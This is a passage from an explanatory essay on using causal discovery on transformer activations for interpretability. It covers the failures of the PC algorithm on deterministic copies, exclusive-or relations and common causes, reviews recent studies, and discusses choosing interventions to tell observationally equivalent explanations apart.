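Suppose that A affects a later unit D only through M, and that M is a one-to-one copy of A. Holding either A or M fixed also fixes the other, so each appears independent of D given the other. PC therefore removes both links to D and leaves it with no cause. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) derives this error from the same kind of example. A researcher who noticed the copy could treat A and M as one variable, but no amount of observational data would show which of them affects D directly. Changing M while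 leaving A alone would show this.

The residual stream makes such copies common in transformers. Some causal discovery methods can detect deterministic relations. However, according to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), the ones that preceded it recover only a set of equivalent graphs and do not allow for hidden common causes.

The "exclusive or" function causes a different failure. Let A and B be fair coins, and let C be 1 if exactly one of them lands heads. Whichever way A lands, C is 1 with probability 1/2, because B must land the other way. C is therefore independent of A, and likewise of B, although the two together determine it. PC removes all three links in its first round of tests, which hold no variables fixed. The colour of a disc in Othello-GPT has this form, since it depends on whether the disc belongs to the player about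 to move and on which colour that player has. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) discusses both failures, using the terms "equivalent edges" for copies and "pseudo-independent relations" for exclusive-or.

The input is also a common cause of everything in the network. Researchers usually deal with a common cause by holding it fixed, but if they hold the whole chess position fixed, no activations vary, so none can correlate. They have to fix only a few properties of the position, which may not be enough to rule out its influence. In the chess example, F might mark an attack on the king that helps only move a. Attacks are more common in open positions, and openness might also affect move b's score, so F and b could correlate even if the network never compares the moves.

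Finally, the measured variables may not be the ones the network uses. Suppose A affects C and C affects B, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step, so that A and B correlate at 0.64. Holding C fixed reduces this to 0. But if researchers have only a learned feature that correlates with C at 0.9, holding that feature fixed leaves a correlation of

(0.64 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.25

With thousands of positions, this is easily significant, so PC would keep a direct link between A and B that doesn't exist. The problem is worse for concepts that always change together. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which sentiment and topic never vary separately in the data, so a method that learns features from those changes cannot separate them.

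### What researchers already know about the network

However, researchers know much more about a network's structure than an epidemiologist knows about a disease. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the network's computation graph as its causal graph. In a single pass, a later layer can't affect an earlier one, which determines the direction of many causal links that correlations leave ambiguous. Three variables can form 25 causal graphs without loops, but only 8 if their order is fixed. For ten variables, the number falls from about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ to 3.5 × 10¹³. In the cancellation example, knowing that the network computes the defence feature before the score would rule out PC's backwards arrow.

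Determinism can even help once the causal graph is known. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that knowing which variables are fully determined by their causes can let researchers calculate effects they otherwise could not, and can reduce the number of variables they need to measure.

In a transformer, almost any activation can influence almost any later one, so the full graph of connections doesn't show which ones matter in real positions. Researchers would have to find the much smaller set that do. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) builds its graphs from counterfactual tests of relevance, and contrasts this with most earlier work, which used connections, activations or correlations.

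Researchers also have less reason to rely on observation with neural networks than in medicine or economics, where experiments may be slow, expensive or unethical. Edits to a network's activations take little compute and are easy to repeat, although they can create unnatural states that observation avoids.

### What causal discovery has recovered

Few studies have applied causal discovery methods to activations, and *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the connection between causal discovery and interpretability "an emerging frontier". The study closest to what Kees and janus proposed is *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026). Its method looks for a small number of hidden factors that summarise the effects many low-level variables have on one another. The method assumes causal sufficiency and faithfulness,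 and that each factor has at least one variable that affects only that factor and at least one that is affected only by it. For neural networks, it can also use the order of the layers.

The first tests used artificial systems with known factors. When the mechanisms into the factors, the mechanisms out of them, or both were linear, the recovered factors correlated with the true ones at 0.83 on average, where 1 is perfect. But in the detailed results, randomly mixing the true factors still gave scores of 0.64 to 0.70, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. The training data also included interventions, so the experiment doesn't show what observation alone could recover.

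Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and applied the method to their 96 hidden activations. The obvious algorithm checks divisibility by 2 and by 3. On a measure that allows for nonlinear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 for matching relevant concepts and 0.07 for matching irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7.

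These controls are too easy. If all numbers were equally common, a factor that carried only the final answer would correlate at about 0.45 with divisibility by 2, 0.63 with divisibility by 3, and almost 0 with divisibility by 7. One factor did correlate at 0.80 with divisibility by 2, which the answer alone can't explain. But the correlation for divisibility by 3 was only 0.32, so there is little evidence that the networks computed it as a separate step. Saulus and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use another strategy, and leave steering experiments to future work.

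Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, learned graphs over sparse-autoencoder features in a version of GPT-2. They tested whether the graphs picked out features that, when altered, had large effects later in the network. Interventions chosen with the graph scored 5.65, against 2.48 for a ranking of the same kind of features without a graph and 1.03 for random choices. This suggests that the graphs help to find influential features, but it doesn't show that the individual links are correct, because nobody knows the true graph. The graphs were stable across repeated runs, but a hidden common cause could produce the same false link every time.

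Other studies recover graphs of things other than the network's internal units. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) applies constraint-based discovery to attention weights, but the resulting graph describes relations among the input symbols. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) works with concepts that a language model extracts from text, after adding counterfactual examples to the data.

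Neuroscience researchers have tested causal inference on systems whose connections were already known. Many of these studies use Granger causality, which tests whether adding one signal's past to another's improves predictions of the second signal. Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, applied it to a small crab circuit. The method produced a link where there was no anatomical connection, because the whole circuit oscillates strongly. In models of the circuit, they also found no direct relationship between the strength of a connection and its Granger score. On the microprocessor described earlier, Jonas and Kording found that the method correctly linked the decoders to the status bits, but also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

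Results on simulated neurons can be much better. *Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction* (2021) reports that, in one case, a simulated network's connections were reconstructed from its activity alone with 100 per cent accuracy. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) finds that accuracy depends on the network's organisation and its pattern of activity, so success on one network does not reliably predict success on another. Transformers look like an unfavourable case because their activations are copied and fully determined.

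### Using observation to choose an intervention

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a limit on how well observations alone can predict the effects of interventions. Suppose two models fit all the observations equally well but disagree about 20 per cent of possible interventions. A method that uses only observations can't determine which model is true, so its expected error rate across the interventions is at least 10 per cent in the worse of the two cases. More data of the same kind doesn't lower this figure if it never includes situations that would distinguish the models.

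To illustrate the problem, researchers trained networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape in 26 per cent of cases. Labels based on colour differed from those based on shape equally often.

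Their solution is to keep every explanation that fits the observations, choose an intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results, and discard those that predict the wrong one. They repeat this until no permitted intervention can distinguish between the explanations that are left. In the digit experiment, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. Observation helps by reducing the number of explanations that need testing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) similarly argues that even if a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder matches a known true one perfectly, showing that it has the expected effect takes "an intervention, not another measurement of the same representation".

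For the two chess scores, the observations might leave only two possible explanations. Either a's score suppresses b's, or the network scores the moves separately. Researchers could then raise a's score directly. The internal score for b should fall if a's score suppresses it, and stay the same otherwise.

This procedure can fail if the true explanation is not on the list. Khanzadeh and colleagues found that when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate explanation relied on, the method could certify a wrong explanation with no sign of error. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69 per cent of these false certificates. Researchers studying search should therefore also try some edits for which all their explanations predict the same result, since a different result would mean that they had missed an explanation.
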